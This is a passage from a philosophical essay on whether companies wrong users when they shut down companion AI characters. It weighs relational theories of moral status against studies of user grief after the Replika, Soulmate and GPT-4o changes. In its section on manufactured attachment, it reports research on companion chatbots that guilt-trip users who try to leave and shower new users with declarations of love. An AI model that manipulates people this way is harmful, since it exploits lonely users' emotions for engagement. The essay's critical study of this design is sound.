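Singh gives Bobier a different answer in *Orphans Cannot Be After-Birth Aborted*, pointing out that Giubilini and Minerva claimed specifically that the *same reasons* justify abortion and infanticide. Those reasons are the social, psychological and economic harms that a parent would suffer from having to raise the child. An orphan has no parent to suffer them, so killing her can't be an "after-birth abortion" in their sense. Since Singh's account was only meant to answer their analogy, orphans are no counterexample to it.

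The reply succeeds on its own terms, but it only limits what the account has to explain. It shows that one kind of reason for killing an orphan is missing, without giving any reason against killing her. Other people may still have reasons to kill her. An orphanage might be short of money, or an uncle might stand to inherit in her place. Most people would think that an orphan needs more protection because she has no parents, and an account that leaves her out doesn't explain why they are right.

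Singh's earlier suggestion about other relationships is more promising. When parents die, a relative, a court or the state usually becomes responsible for the child, and whoever takes on that responsibility has a reason not to kill her. This would cover most orphans, but not those nobody has taken in.

To cover the orphan as well, Singh could say that a newborn is a "proper object" of parental responsibility because she is the kind of being who *should* have a parent, whether or not she has one. But she is presumably that kind of being because she is helpless and because of the person she could become, and those are facts about her rather than about a relationship.

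### The Hershenovs' objection

David and Rose Hershenov, whom Singh cites for the view that abortion and infanticide are both wrong, argue that relationships never create the duties that relational accounts say they do. They mainly criticize a theory by the philosophers Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum. On that theory, raising a child changes the nature of what the child does. A baby's babbling is an early and incomplete version of a person's speech, because someone is raising the baby to be a person. No one is raising a puppy with the same mental abilities to be a person. An abandoned baby is also protected, because someone *could* raise her.

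The Hershenovs answer with imaginary cases. In one, the young of another species start out with minds like a puppy's and grow into persons without anyone raising them. It would be strange to think that they matter less than human babies just because they need no help. In another, ordinary pigs would turn into persons if someone raised them on Mars. Few people would conclude that pigs on Earth already have a special status, even though someone could raise them to be persons. The Hershenovs also return to Tooley's kitten and imagine that its owner is raising it with the intention of giving it the injection. They think it would still matter no more than any other kitten.

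They conclude that a baby's potential for healthy development matters, and that raising her is only the usual way of realizing it. They say that even a being without a mind has an interest in developing healthily as a member of its kind. That interest would be a direct reason, which can't apply here because we are assuming the being has no interest in continuing. It is also unclear what healthy development would be for a companion character, since it has no species and no normal course of growth.

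The cases about pigs and kittens count against the status claim, but they barely weaken the reasons claim. If the kitten's owner had promised a neighbor's child to raise it and give it to her, he would owe it to the child not to kill the kitten, and nobody else would have that reason.

### An infant with no relationships

McMahan offers a more direct test by revising his case of the orphaned newborn whose organs could save other children. In the new version, the infant is healthy but very premature, and her dead parents had no living relatives or friends. Her organs would save four three-year-olds. The doctors can't save three of these children by sacrificing the fourth, because illness has damaged the children's own organs.

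Most people strongly believe that it would be wrong to kill her. Family ties can't explain that belief, because she has none in McMahan's case. He also describes a case with a parent but almost no one else, in which a scientist gives birth alone in a remote cabin. An insect infects the baby with a virus that would do the baby little harm but would leave the mother in moderate chronic pain for the rest of her life. Snow has trapped them, help is two weeks away, and she can avoid infection only by putting the baby outside, where it would die. Almost no one thinks it would be permissible for her to do that.

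Most people condemn both the killing in the cabin and the killing in the hospital. If they objected to infanticide mainly because of what parents owe their children, they should object much less to the killing in the hospital, where the infant has no parent and her death would save four lives instead of sparing one person pain. Relational reasons may add something to the case against the mother, but they can't be the main source of the common conviction that killing infants is wrong.

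McMahan doesn't conclude that the conviction is correct. He compares the newborn with a fetus at the same stage of development whose organs could save four children. Most of his students say it would be wrong to abort the fetus for its organs. But if he first asks them about a woman who aborts such a fetus to spare herself chronic pain, most accept that abortion, and most then also accept the one that saves four children. If the order of the questions can change people's answers, their first reactions to the newborn's case may also be unreliable.

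The philosopher Stephen Mulhall objected that this way of thinking leaves out too much in his review of the book in which McMahan first described the orphaned newborn. He criticized McMahan for assuming that the mother's wishes stopped counting when she died. He wrote that the people who would carry out the killing or benefit from it might "feel an obligation to the memory of the newborn's dead mother".

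McMahan agrees that this is relevant, but doubts that it could outweigh a net saving of three children's lives. He then imagines that the mother believed parents may put their own living children first, but was otherwise a utilitarian. She would have refused to sacrifice her baby while she herself was alive, but would have thought the sacrifice morally required if she died. Her wishes would now favor killing the infant. People who find infanticide unthinkable would object just as much as before, so their objection can't rest on respect for the mother. McMahan concludes that if killing the newborn is wrong, it is wrong because of the newborn's own nature and status.

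He is right about what the objection rests on, but a more limited version of Mulhall's point still holds. An obligation to a dead mother can last even when nobody alive wants her child, unlike a third-party reason that depends on what living people want. The obligation is probably not strong enough to outweigh four lives.

McMahan's case also retains one relationship, between the hospital and the newborn it has admitted as a patient. A hospital isn't normally free to kill one patient for the benefit of others. This duty comes from having taken someone into its care, rather than from kinship or affection. It is uncertain how strong the duty is here, because the hospital has also taken in the four children, who have a great deal to lose, while the newborn, by assumption, does not. Still, an institution can have such a duty, and a company might have a similar one.

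### Relational accounts of robots

Some philosophers have applied the status claim to machines. In *Robot rights?* (2010), Mark Coeckelbergh proposed that people give moral consideration to entities within social relations, rather than entities earning it by having the right properties. On this view, how a robot appears to the people who live with it is part of what matters. David Gunkel, in *Robot Rights* (2018), drew on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that a person who encounters another has to respond before knowing what the other is. Gunkel inferred that people should ask how to treat a robot without waiting to settle what it is.

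Both were reacting to two difficulties. Philosophers disagree about which properties confer moral status, and nobody can directly observe whether another being is conscious. Gunkel adds that powerful people have long denied that others had the required properties, and mistreated them on that basis.

Slaveholders, however, stood in social relations with the people they enslaved, and those relations gave the enslaved almost no standing. Someone who says that the enslaved were owed better treatment all along seems to be appealing to what they were, not to how others related to them. Vincent Müller, in *Is it time for robot rights?* (2021), argues that the relational approach is poorly motivated and has highly problematic consequences. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, in *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), object that the debate over robot rights draws attention away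 from the people whom these technologies harm, for example through lost privacy and exploited labor.

Porter's man who loves his car is a problem for the relational approach too. A user's feelings for a companion are easier to understand than feelings for a car, because the companion answers, remembers and seems to care, but they aren't evidence of moral status if the companion has nothing at stake. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel wanted a way to decide how to treat machines without first knowing what goes on inside them. Here we are assuming that the companion has no interest in continuing, which removes one of the main motives for their approach. A weaker version of their view is still useful, which is that people live with these systems as if with someone, and anyone who ends one has to take that into account.

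### To whom a one-sided bond creates duties

The bond between the user and her companion seems to go only one way, but that alone doesn't prevent it from creating duties. A newborn does nothing for her parents on purpose and may not yet recognize them, yet they owe her a great deal. In the newborn's case, though, the duty falls on the parents because they can act and she can't, and most people think they owe it *to her* because she has needs of her own.

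Being attached to someone is usually not enough to put that person under a duty. A singer may retire even if a fan has loved him for twenty years. But if he had written to her by name every evening, asked about her mother's illness and told her he had missed her, he would have led her to rely on him, and he couldn't decently stop writing without a word.

In the companion case, the company is the one that can act. It built the character, decides whether the character keeps running, and profited when the user came back each evening. If anyone has a duty because of this bond, the company does. The user herself has very little duty to the companion, because even if she promised never to leave it, cancelling her account would let nobody down.

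One way to tell whom the company owes this duty is to ask who could release it. If a user says she has finished with her companion and wants it deleted, the company can delete it without violating any duty that arose from the bond. Her power to waive the duty suggests that the company owed it to her. But most people would say that neither the newborn girl's parents nor the adoptive couple could give anyone permission to kill her. This difference would be expected if the common view about infants rests partly on a direct reason against killing them, and there is no direct reason against deleting the companion.

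### Whether a company has taken on a dependant

The user's need doesn't by itself give her a claim on the company's money and computers. In a 2024 article, Singh makes a similar argument about infants. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a right to life doesn't include a right to use someone else's body. Singh adds that it doesn't include a right to the years of other people's time and money that raising a baby takes. So even if newborns had a right to life, that right couldn't explain why parents may not let them starve. Singh's explanation is that the parents have taken on the role of parent and its responsibilities.

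If the user has a claim, it must therefore come from a role the company has taken on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents* lists biology, causation and social construction among the accounts of where parental obligations come from. A company has no biological tie to its users, but it can cause someone to depend on it and can step into a role that people recognize. Singh observes that people become parents through a series of choices, not just by declaring it. A company makes comparable choices when it advertises a character as a friend and designs it to remember the user's troubles and ask her to come back.

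One might object that people can withdraw their help, but the argument for this doesn't carry over to a company that keeps servers running. In Thomson's example, someone wakes up connected to a sick violinist who needs the use of her kidneys for nine months, and Thomson thinks she may disconnect herself. Singh argues that she could do so even if she had agreed beforehand, just as people may withdraw sexual consent at any time. That freedom exists to protect people's control over their own bodies, and the company isn't giving up control of anyone's body by running servers.

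A better objection is that the user is an adult. A baby can't choose her parents, understand a contract or find help elsewhere. The user knew that she was talking to a commercial product, and the terms of service probably said that it could close. She is therefore much less dependent than a child. But a sentence in the terms matters less if the character told her every week that it would always be there. And some users are children, or have few other people to turn to, which brings them closer to being dependants.

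A therapist is a closer comparison than a parent. Therapists invite people to confide in them and know that some will come to rely on them. They may still retire, move away or give up a practice that loses money, but they are expected to warn their patients, leave time for a last conversation and help them find someone else. A duty of this kind mainly governs how the relationship ends. It would rule out switching off the companion overnight, but it wouldn't require a company to run at a loss for as long as anyone was attached to one of its characters.

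How much the company owes depends on what it did to create the bond. A company owes less to a user who grows fond of a coding assistant it never presented as a friend. If it promised permanence, it owes more, perhaps including a serious effort to find a new owner for the character. Companies can also limit the duty in advance. Foster parents take in a child knowing that the arrangement may be temporary, and nobody accuses them of abandoning the child when it ends as planned, though they may not leave the child partway through. Similarly, a company that told users plainly from the first conversation that it could guarantee a character for only a year at a time would owe them less when the year ended.

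## Measuring what users lose when a companion AI ends

The user's loss is the main third-party reason against shutting down a companion AI. A user's statement that her heart is broken is some evidence of how much she would lose, but a company with millions of users also needs to know how many feel as she does, how strongly, and for how long. Researchers have read public posts, surveyed and interviewed users, and asked people to imagine losing a companion. This research leaves little doubt that some users grieve, but it doesn't provide a good estimate of how many.

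### How close users feel to a companion

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School has led much of this research. He and his colleagues began with Replika, an app in which each user has a companion who may be a friend, partner or spouse. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 101 users from Reddit forums about the app. Each user rated eight relationships, from a stranger to a close family member, for support, satisfaction and closeness. The companion scored higher than a close friend and every other relationship except a close family member.

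These users were probably unusual people. They felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest they may be more reclusive than average. Most paid for a monthly subscription.

In a second survey, 120 Replika users imagined that things they cared about had ceased to exist. They expected losing their companion to disappoint them about as much as losing a favorite app (both scored about 75 on a 100-point scale), but they expected to mourn the companion more than any other technology. They rated their expected mourning at 64 for the companion, 47 for a favorite brand and 75 for a pet. So the users distinguished grief from disappointment at losing a useful product, though they were only predicting their feelings.

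Users of general-purpose assistants seem to be less attached. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports a similar survey in which ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships.

### What users wrote after two updates

In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play without warning, and companions that used to flirt back began changing the subject. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5, which many users found colder. Neither company closed its service, but some users felt that their companion was gone.

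*Mourning the loss of AI companions*, published by De Freitas and his colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, compares 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after these updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT ones, Boles reports. Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% of those on Replika and 15% of those on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". According to De Freitas, the published paper keeps the preprint's surveys of Replika users and also includes controlled experiments. The analysis of the ChatGPT update was not in the preprint.

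The preprint gives more detail about Replika, based on a smaller set of 12,793 posts. De Freitas and colleagues found that negative posts didn't rise at the same time of year in 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal of role-play very probably caused the change.

It's harder to tell from the change in posts how users in general felt. The number of posts per day quadrupled, from 93 to 374, so many people were writing more than usual or for the first time. If unhappy users post more and contented ones stay silent, the share of negative posts can triple even if most users hardly care. The size of the rise also depends on how researchers select and classify posts. The preprint's daily averages imply that 25% of Replika posts were negative before the update, nearly twice the published figure, although both versions give 38% afterward.

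Software also mislabels posts. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that a program had labeled as sad, and found that 65 expressed sadness explicitly and 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion. Posts containing phrases about mental health rose from 4 to 63, which was still under 1% of the total, while posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. These counts show that a negative post doesn't always express grief, but they don't show that money mattered more to users, who may be readier to ask for a refund in public than to admit to despair.

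The pattern extends beyond these two companies. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases from 19 platforms in which a company changed or ended its users' companions. They estimated how far the language on the platforms' Reddit forums departed from its previous course, using other data series to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal feeling and grief all rose immediately. The effects were generally worse when the change removed more of what sustained the relationship.

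However, when users didn't lose their companions altogether, Do and colleagues included a case only if there was a documented negative reaction to it. This sensibly left out trivial updates, but it means their results can't show how often a change upsets people. An update that bothered nobody would not be on their list, even if it altered every companion.

### What users believe they have lost

De Freitas and colleagues think that users mourn because they believe the original companion no longer exists, even if something with the same name still answers them. To test this, they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some imagined that the companion behaved as before, and others that it had turned cold and rejected them. Half of each group also read that the company would let them go back to the old version. In another experiment, 302 users imagined either no change or one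 of two improvements. The improved companion either understood language better or could talk with thousands more people at once and be in love with hundreds of them.

| Imagined update | Average mourning score, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| First experiment: no change | 8 |
| First experiment: no change, with the option to go back | 16 |
| First experiment: companion turns cold | 51 |
| First experiment: companion turns cold, with the option to go back | 39 |
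| Second experiment: no change | 14 |
| Second experiment: better language | 21 |
| Second experiment: companion also loves hundreds of others | 40 |

Because people were randomly assigned an update to imagine, the differences in mourning must come from what they imagined. Even an improvement made them mourn if it spoiled the relationship. The option to go back reduced mourning, but it was still far higher than when nothing had changed.

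There is weaker evidence that believing the companion is gone causes the mourning. People who imagined the cold companion were more likely to think it had lost its identity, and statistically this belief accounted for much of their mourning. But the researchers randomly assigned the updates, not the beliefs, and asked about belief and mourning on the same page. Someone who already felt bereaved might have agreed more readily that the old companion was gone.

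*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports the same link in a survey of real Replika users soon after the 2023 update. Those who thought their companion's identity had changed more also mourned more and reported worse mental health. Together these results suggest that users judge whether a companion has survived by its psychological traits, as Tooley did in his reprogramming case.

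### Whether another companion would do

The best evidence on whether users can replace a companion after a complete shutdown comes from Soulmate, an app that closed in September 2023. Users learned of the closure a few days ahead. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, saw them discussing it on a forum and obtained ethics approval within about a day, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* She posted a request there, and 58 users answered her open-ended questions in the days around the shutdown.

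Most of the users described the loss as a death, literally or metaphorically. A few were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University's School of Information Studies. Banks told Scientific American that the users knew the chatbot was not a real person but thought their feelings about the connection were real. This matters because a company might otherwise dismiss their grief by saying they had mistaken the chatbot for a person.

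How users coped depended partly on what they thought the companion was. Some thought it could be moved and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service. Others thought it was bound to the app and grieved for it as dead. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found a similar attitude among people protesting against the loss of GPT-4o. One had a companion called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another model working from a perfect written description of Rui would presumably not have satisfied this user.

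Banks could find this variety because she let people answer in their own words. But her participants volunteered, and people who barely noticed the closure had little reason to reply to a request on a forum. She also heard from participants within days, too early to learn whether the reincarnated companions were any good or whether users still missed the old ones a year later.

*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) examined people's relationships with general-purpose chatbots, using 13 interviews, 43 survey responses, and 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. Updates and new safety restrictions disturbed these relationships more than disapproval from friends or strangers did. One user compared a restricted companion to someone "lobotomized".

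Yet the disruptions rarely ended the relationships. Users kept documents describing their shared history, used agreed words to bring back the companion's old manner, or moved the companion to another company's model. Some preferred the new version, including one who thought her companion had become clearer, more emotionally intelligent and "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". The forum's tone changed little immediately after GPT-5 came out, but it gradually worsened.

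These people could still use ChatGPT to rebuild their companions. They also belonged to online communities devoted to AI companions. Users who gave up after the update and left those communities, whether heartbroken or bored, would have been hard to find. The study therefore shows that some users can recover a companion, but not what proportion can.

In the companion case, the company can't assume that the user's loss is small because other services exist, or total because she says her companion is unique. The company could offer her the character's description and memories, let her try them on another model before the shutdown, and ask whether the result is still the companion she knows.

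### Grief and demands for a choice

The #Keep4o protest persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o within days, but the company retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Lai collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag, made on X by 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and about 13% expressed practical dependence on it, for instance in creative work. Both figures include the 6% of posts that expressed both. Most posts fitted none of the study's ten categories, so the protest expressed more than grief.

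Lai then asked what turned private complaints into a collective protest. She used lists of words and phrases to find posts that mentioned losing a choice, and compared them with the other posts. Demands for rights appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of the others. Expressions of grief and betrayal appeared in 19.3% and 13.4%, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

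She attributes the contrast to reactance, the tendency of people to resist when someone openly restricts their freedom. Users who write that OpenAI "forced" GPT-5 on them are complaining that it overrode them, so they demand a right to choose. Grief is a response to losing the companion. If a fire had destroyed every copy of GPT-4o, its users could have grieved just as much, but they would have had nobody to demand a choice from.

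This is plausible, but the numbers behind it are small. Posts that only said a choice had been removed demanded rights no more often than the rest. The steep rise came from 31 posts that used the most coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", and 16 of those demanded rights. Also, people who like political language may use it for both the complaint and the demand. Lai detected no link between lost choice and grief, but the figures don't rule out that posts about lost choice were more than twice as likely as others to express grief.

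If she is right, the number of angry posts is a poor measure of how many users are bereaved. Asking users before a change might prevent much of the anger without reducing the grief. Letting them keep the old companion could reduce both. In De Freitas's experiment, even the promise of being able to go back lowered mourning.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the same protest for eight months and used a language model to sort 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 29% mentioned users' rights, and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. But most posts gave no reason, so relationships appear as a reason in only 15% of all the posts clear enough to classify. A company could make attachment look central to the protest by quoting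 the 37%, or minor by quoting the 15%.

### How common, lasting and serious the grief is

None of these percentages is a percentage of users. The 12,793 Replika posts in the 2024 preprint came from 3,784 people, when the app had about 2.5 million active users, so roughly one user in 660 posted. The rest may have grieved in private or not noticed the update. Boles quotes De Freitas's prediction that people who post on Reddit will react more strongly than the average person, but nobody has measured by how much.

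The complaints about GPT-5 show how large the gap might be. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) looked at 1,332 of them from the week after its release and found that at least 30.5% involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. The paper notes that earlier research had put such engagement at 1.8% of overall use, and it treats the difference as some evidence of how hard the change hit these users. That may be right, but the same difference would appear if emotionally engaged users lost no more than others and were much more likely to write about it.

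Surveys of users have a similar problem because people choose whether to answer, as the psychologist Rose Guingrich pointed out to Scientific American. In an MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular users of companions, only 15% logged on every day. The user in the companion case, who confides in hers nearly every evening, may therefore be unlike most of the people the closure would affect.

Researchers know even less about how long the grief lasts. De Freitas and colleagues report that negative Replika posts stayed above their earlier level for nearly a month, but their data stop at the end of February 2023, less than four weeks after the update, so they could not have observed a much longer effect. Wu found that #Keep4o posts peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 and then declined, but had not stopped by the end of March. The decline may not mean that grief faded, because people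 also stop campaigning when they give up hope. To learn whether grief fades, researchers would have to follow the same people over time.

Grief for a companion AI may also not ease with time as it does after a death. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied online communities of companion users and found that reactions depended partly on whether people thought the loss was final. A user who believes the company could restore her companion at any time may find it harder to stop waiting for its return.

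It is also unclear how often the distress amounts to clinical harm. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, reviewed 14 studies of emotional dependence on companions and of grief after losing or changing them. The reports of severe distress came largely from what users wrote or told interviewers, not from diagnoses made with standard tests. A user who posts that she is "depressed" may be seriously ill or having a bad week. She may also have been depressed before the companion changed or ended, since some people turn to companions because they are already lonely or unwell.

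According to *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, distress after suddenly losing a source of support may be an expected response, although the danger may be greater in rare cases, such as delusional attachment. A company shouldn't treat every grieving user as a patient or dismiss grief that falls short of an illness. Most people who mourn a parent aren't ill either, and they have still lost a great deal. The rare cases need separate attention because a few suicides would matter enormously but would barely change an average.

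Some users may end up better off. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues report that losing a companion sometimes led people to spend more time with other people. Researchers are unlikely to find users who feel relieved on forums for people who miss their companions.

### What a company would have to measure

A company that is considering a closure has a list of its users, which outside researchers lack. It could draw a random sample from that list, including people who seldom open the app, and pay them to answer so that it doesn't hear only from the most attached. It would also have to report how many refused.

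A study of a large service needs a large sample, because even a small percentage of its users can be many people. If nobody in a random sample of 1,000 users showed severe grief, the true proportion could still be as high as about 0.3%. For a service with 12 million monthly users, such as Character.ai, 0.3% would be 36,000 people.

The first survey has to come before users hear about the closure, because many begin to grieve at the announcement. It should cover loneliness, depression and friendships, so that researchers can later separate new distress from old. The company could then question the same people a week, a month, six months and a year after the shutdown. Standard scales for depression and anxiety would work, but scales for grief after a human death would need rewording and testing first. Clinicians could interview those with the highest scores, and the company would need to have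 help ready for anyone in danger.

Before-and-after scores aren't enough, since people's moods change for other reasons. The company needs a comparison group, ideally similar users of a service that isn't closing. It could also shut down in stages and choose at random who loses access first, although those still waiting would know what was coming and might already be grieving. Researchers could also study past closures, such as the Chinese shutdowns. Sixth Tone reports that Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to another app, while Alibaba's Qwen shut down at once. Researchers could compare the two groups of users if they allowed for how the groups differed beforehand.

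The surveys should also cover what users did after the closure. A user who rebuilt her companion elsewhere and is happy with it has lost less than one who tried and failed. Someone who now sees more of her friends may be better off. The relevant loss is how much worse users fare than they would have if the companion had continued, taking into account any harm it would have done them.

Finally, the company should report how many people suffer badly, not only the average. An average grief score of 5 out of 100 could mean that every user is slightly sad, or that 95% feel nothing and 5% are devastated. At Character.ai's size, that 5% would be 600,000 people.

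## Deciding how much users' attachment should count

A company that knows how many of its users will grieve still has to decide how much their grief should count. People who favor a shutdown often say that attachment to an AI companion counts for little. They say that the attachment rests on a mistake, that the company manufactured it for profit, that it harms the user, or that she will get over the loss.

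Any of these may be true of a particular user. But her suffering doesn't by itself give her a claim to have the companion kept. Suppose a medical board takes away the license of a doctor who has been overprescribing painkillers. Some of his patients adore him and will be miserable. Even if they are wrong about him, the board should make sure that another doctor takes them on quickly, but it doesn't follow that he should keep his license. In the same way, a user's suffering is a reason to warn her, give her time and offer her help, whatever caused it. She has a claim that the company keep her companion only if it gives her something she would still want if she understood what it was, and only if this justifies the expense and harm to her and everyone else.

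### Whether the attachment rests on a mistake

If AI companions have no interest in continuing, some users are wrong about them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion once the user was no longer there to talk to her, and who imagined her curled up forever in a corner of her virtual space. If nothing can be bad for the companion, this fear is a reason to tell the user the truth gently, but not a reason to keep the companion running.

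Other users would still want the same thing after learning the truth. The woman in the companion case may value her evenings because she can say anything without embarrassment and talking helps her think. Neither benefit requires the companion to have feelings. The Soulmate users grieved even though they knew their companions weren't people.

The difficult case is a user who values her companion mainly because she thinks it loves her. If she stopped believing that, she might no longer want it, and she would then have no claim to have it kept. She would still be hurt, perhaps more than before. A company can't use a message like "I love him" to tell whether a user's attachment depends on this belief, because people say the same about fictional characters.

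The company may also have encouraged the mistake. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that people who spent a month talking to a chatbot built to seek closeness became more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. A company that designs such a chatbot is in a poor position to dismiss its users as deluded.

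### Whether it matters that a company produced the attachment

Companies earn money when users come back, and some of their products seem designed to make leaving hard. Knox and colleagues describe research in which popular companions often responded to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or by hinting at something the user would miss. They also cite a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission that accuses Replika of overwhelming new users with declarations of love.

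An attachment doesn't count for less just because a company caused it. Toy companies design stuffed bears to be lovable, and we don't discount a child's love for her bear because of that. Manipulation is different, since it exploits a weakness or hides what is going on. If the company showed the user how it had written her companion's goodbyes, she might feel used and want to leave. But if she didn't mind and wanted to stay, it's hard to see why the company's tricks should weaken her claim.

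A company that manipulates a user into becoming attached usually owes her more as a result. A landlord who lied to get a tenant to move in can't cite the lie as a reason to evict her. But the company also can't use the attachment for its own benefit. If a regulator wants to close a harmful service and the company replies that millions of people would be heartbroken, the regulator should take their heartbreak seriously without treating it as a reason to side with the company.

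### Whether the bond does users good

If a companion makes its user lonelier, keeping it may be worse for her than losing it. Researchers have studied whether this happens, but mostly in people much less attached than the user in the companion case.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two linked studies of ChatGPT. In one, researchers used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). They also collected 4,076 survey responses to compare the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice mode users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend. The heaviest users were slightly more likely to, and they reported slightly more distress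 when its voice or personality changed.

In the other study, an experiment called *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average (a regression coefficient of −0.02, on a scale from 1 to 4) but also socialized slightly less with other people (−0.02, on a scale from 0 to 5). Everyone used a chatbot, so the study can't show that the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season might explain them.

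After adjusting for starting scores, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier (0.03) and more emotionally dependent on it (0.10, on a scale from 1 to 5), and they socialized less (−0.05). But participants chose how long to talk, so some may have talked more because they were getting lonelier. The conditions the researchers assigned had small, mixed effects. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (0.03), but less dependent (−0.06).

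Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of warmth directly by changing the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, so they could turn its relationship-seeking up or down by degrees. At the top setting, the model was warm, spoke of its own feelings and experiences, and tried to get closer to the user. At the bottom, it was formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares people given the relationship-seeking versions with those given the relationship-avoiding ones.

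| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| Finding the AI engaging | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wanting AI companionship in the future | +5.8 points |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Believing that AI is really conscious | +4.9 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (could be chance) |

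The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the others in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at parting rose over the same month. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can go on wanting something that they like less and less. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. The researchers estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one would produce one extra case of this pattern. That number falls to 11 people if they also discuss emotional topics instead of politics.

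A month of talking to a warm chatbot had almost no average effect on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations), so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. However, the experiment compared a warm chatbot with a cold one, and a few people could have been badly hurt or greatly helped without changing the average much. People who discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse off than those who discussed politics (−0.06 standard deviations). But they did about as well as a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that they missed a benefit rather than suffered a harm.

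In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, a team led by Aalto University in Finland, studied people who had chosen a companion for themselves. They identified Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" and compared their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these users with people who had similar posting histories but posted about other chatbots, voice assistants, or no AI at all. Language suggesting loneliness increased by an estimated 63% to 106%, depending on the comparison group, and language suggesting suicidal thoughts increased by 28% to 52%.

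The absolute changes were much smaller. Yuan and colleagues compared how each group changed over time and found that the share of posts suggesting loneliness rose by about half a percentage point more among Replika users than among the others. The share suggesting suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points more. Even increases this small could matter a great deal, since some of these posts may come from people in danger.

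It is less clear that Replika caused the change. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* also reports interviews with 18 companion users, who often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup. Someone whose husband has just left may download Replika and write sadder posts because he left. Matching people on their earlier posts can't rule this out. The researchers also found their Replika users through posts written from January 2023 onward, and the company removed erotic role-play that February. Losing a companion, rather than having one, may therefore have caused some of the distress.

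In the interviews, users described comfort, a place to speak freely and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, but also over-reliance and withdrawal from other people. Aalto University says the researchers don't think their findings settle whether relying on AI for emotional support is good or bad.

This evidence is a good reason to worry about heavy use and about designs meant to create closeness. It is too weak to justify a company telling the user in the companion case that it is closing the service for her own good. Her two years of nearly nightly conversations are far outside what the experiments tested. Even if she had better evidence that the companion was bad for her, she might reasonably prefer to keep it, as adults keep many habits that do them some harm. If the harm were serious enough to justify ending the companion, it would outweigh her grief, but the grief would be just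 as real, as it is when people leave partners who were bad for them.

### Whether the attachment will fade or move to a successor

Nobody yet knows how quickly bereaved users recover. If most feel better within a month, the loss is much smaller than if they grieve for years, and a company should take that into account, though they will still have had a miserable month. Recovery also doesn't prove that nothing valuable was lost, just as a widower's recovery after two years doesn't prove that his wife didn't matter.

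Attachment may not fade while people still use the product. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, sadness at parting rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI.

A user loses less if she can move to a successor that gives her what she valued. But this point is hard to reconcile with the claim that her attachment was harming her. A company can't be closing a product for its users' sake if it says that their attachment to it is unhealthy and that they will soon be just as attached to its replacement.

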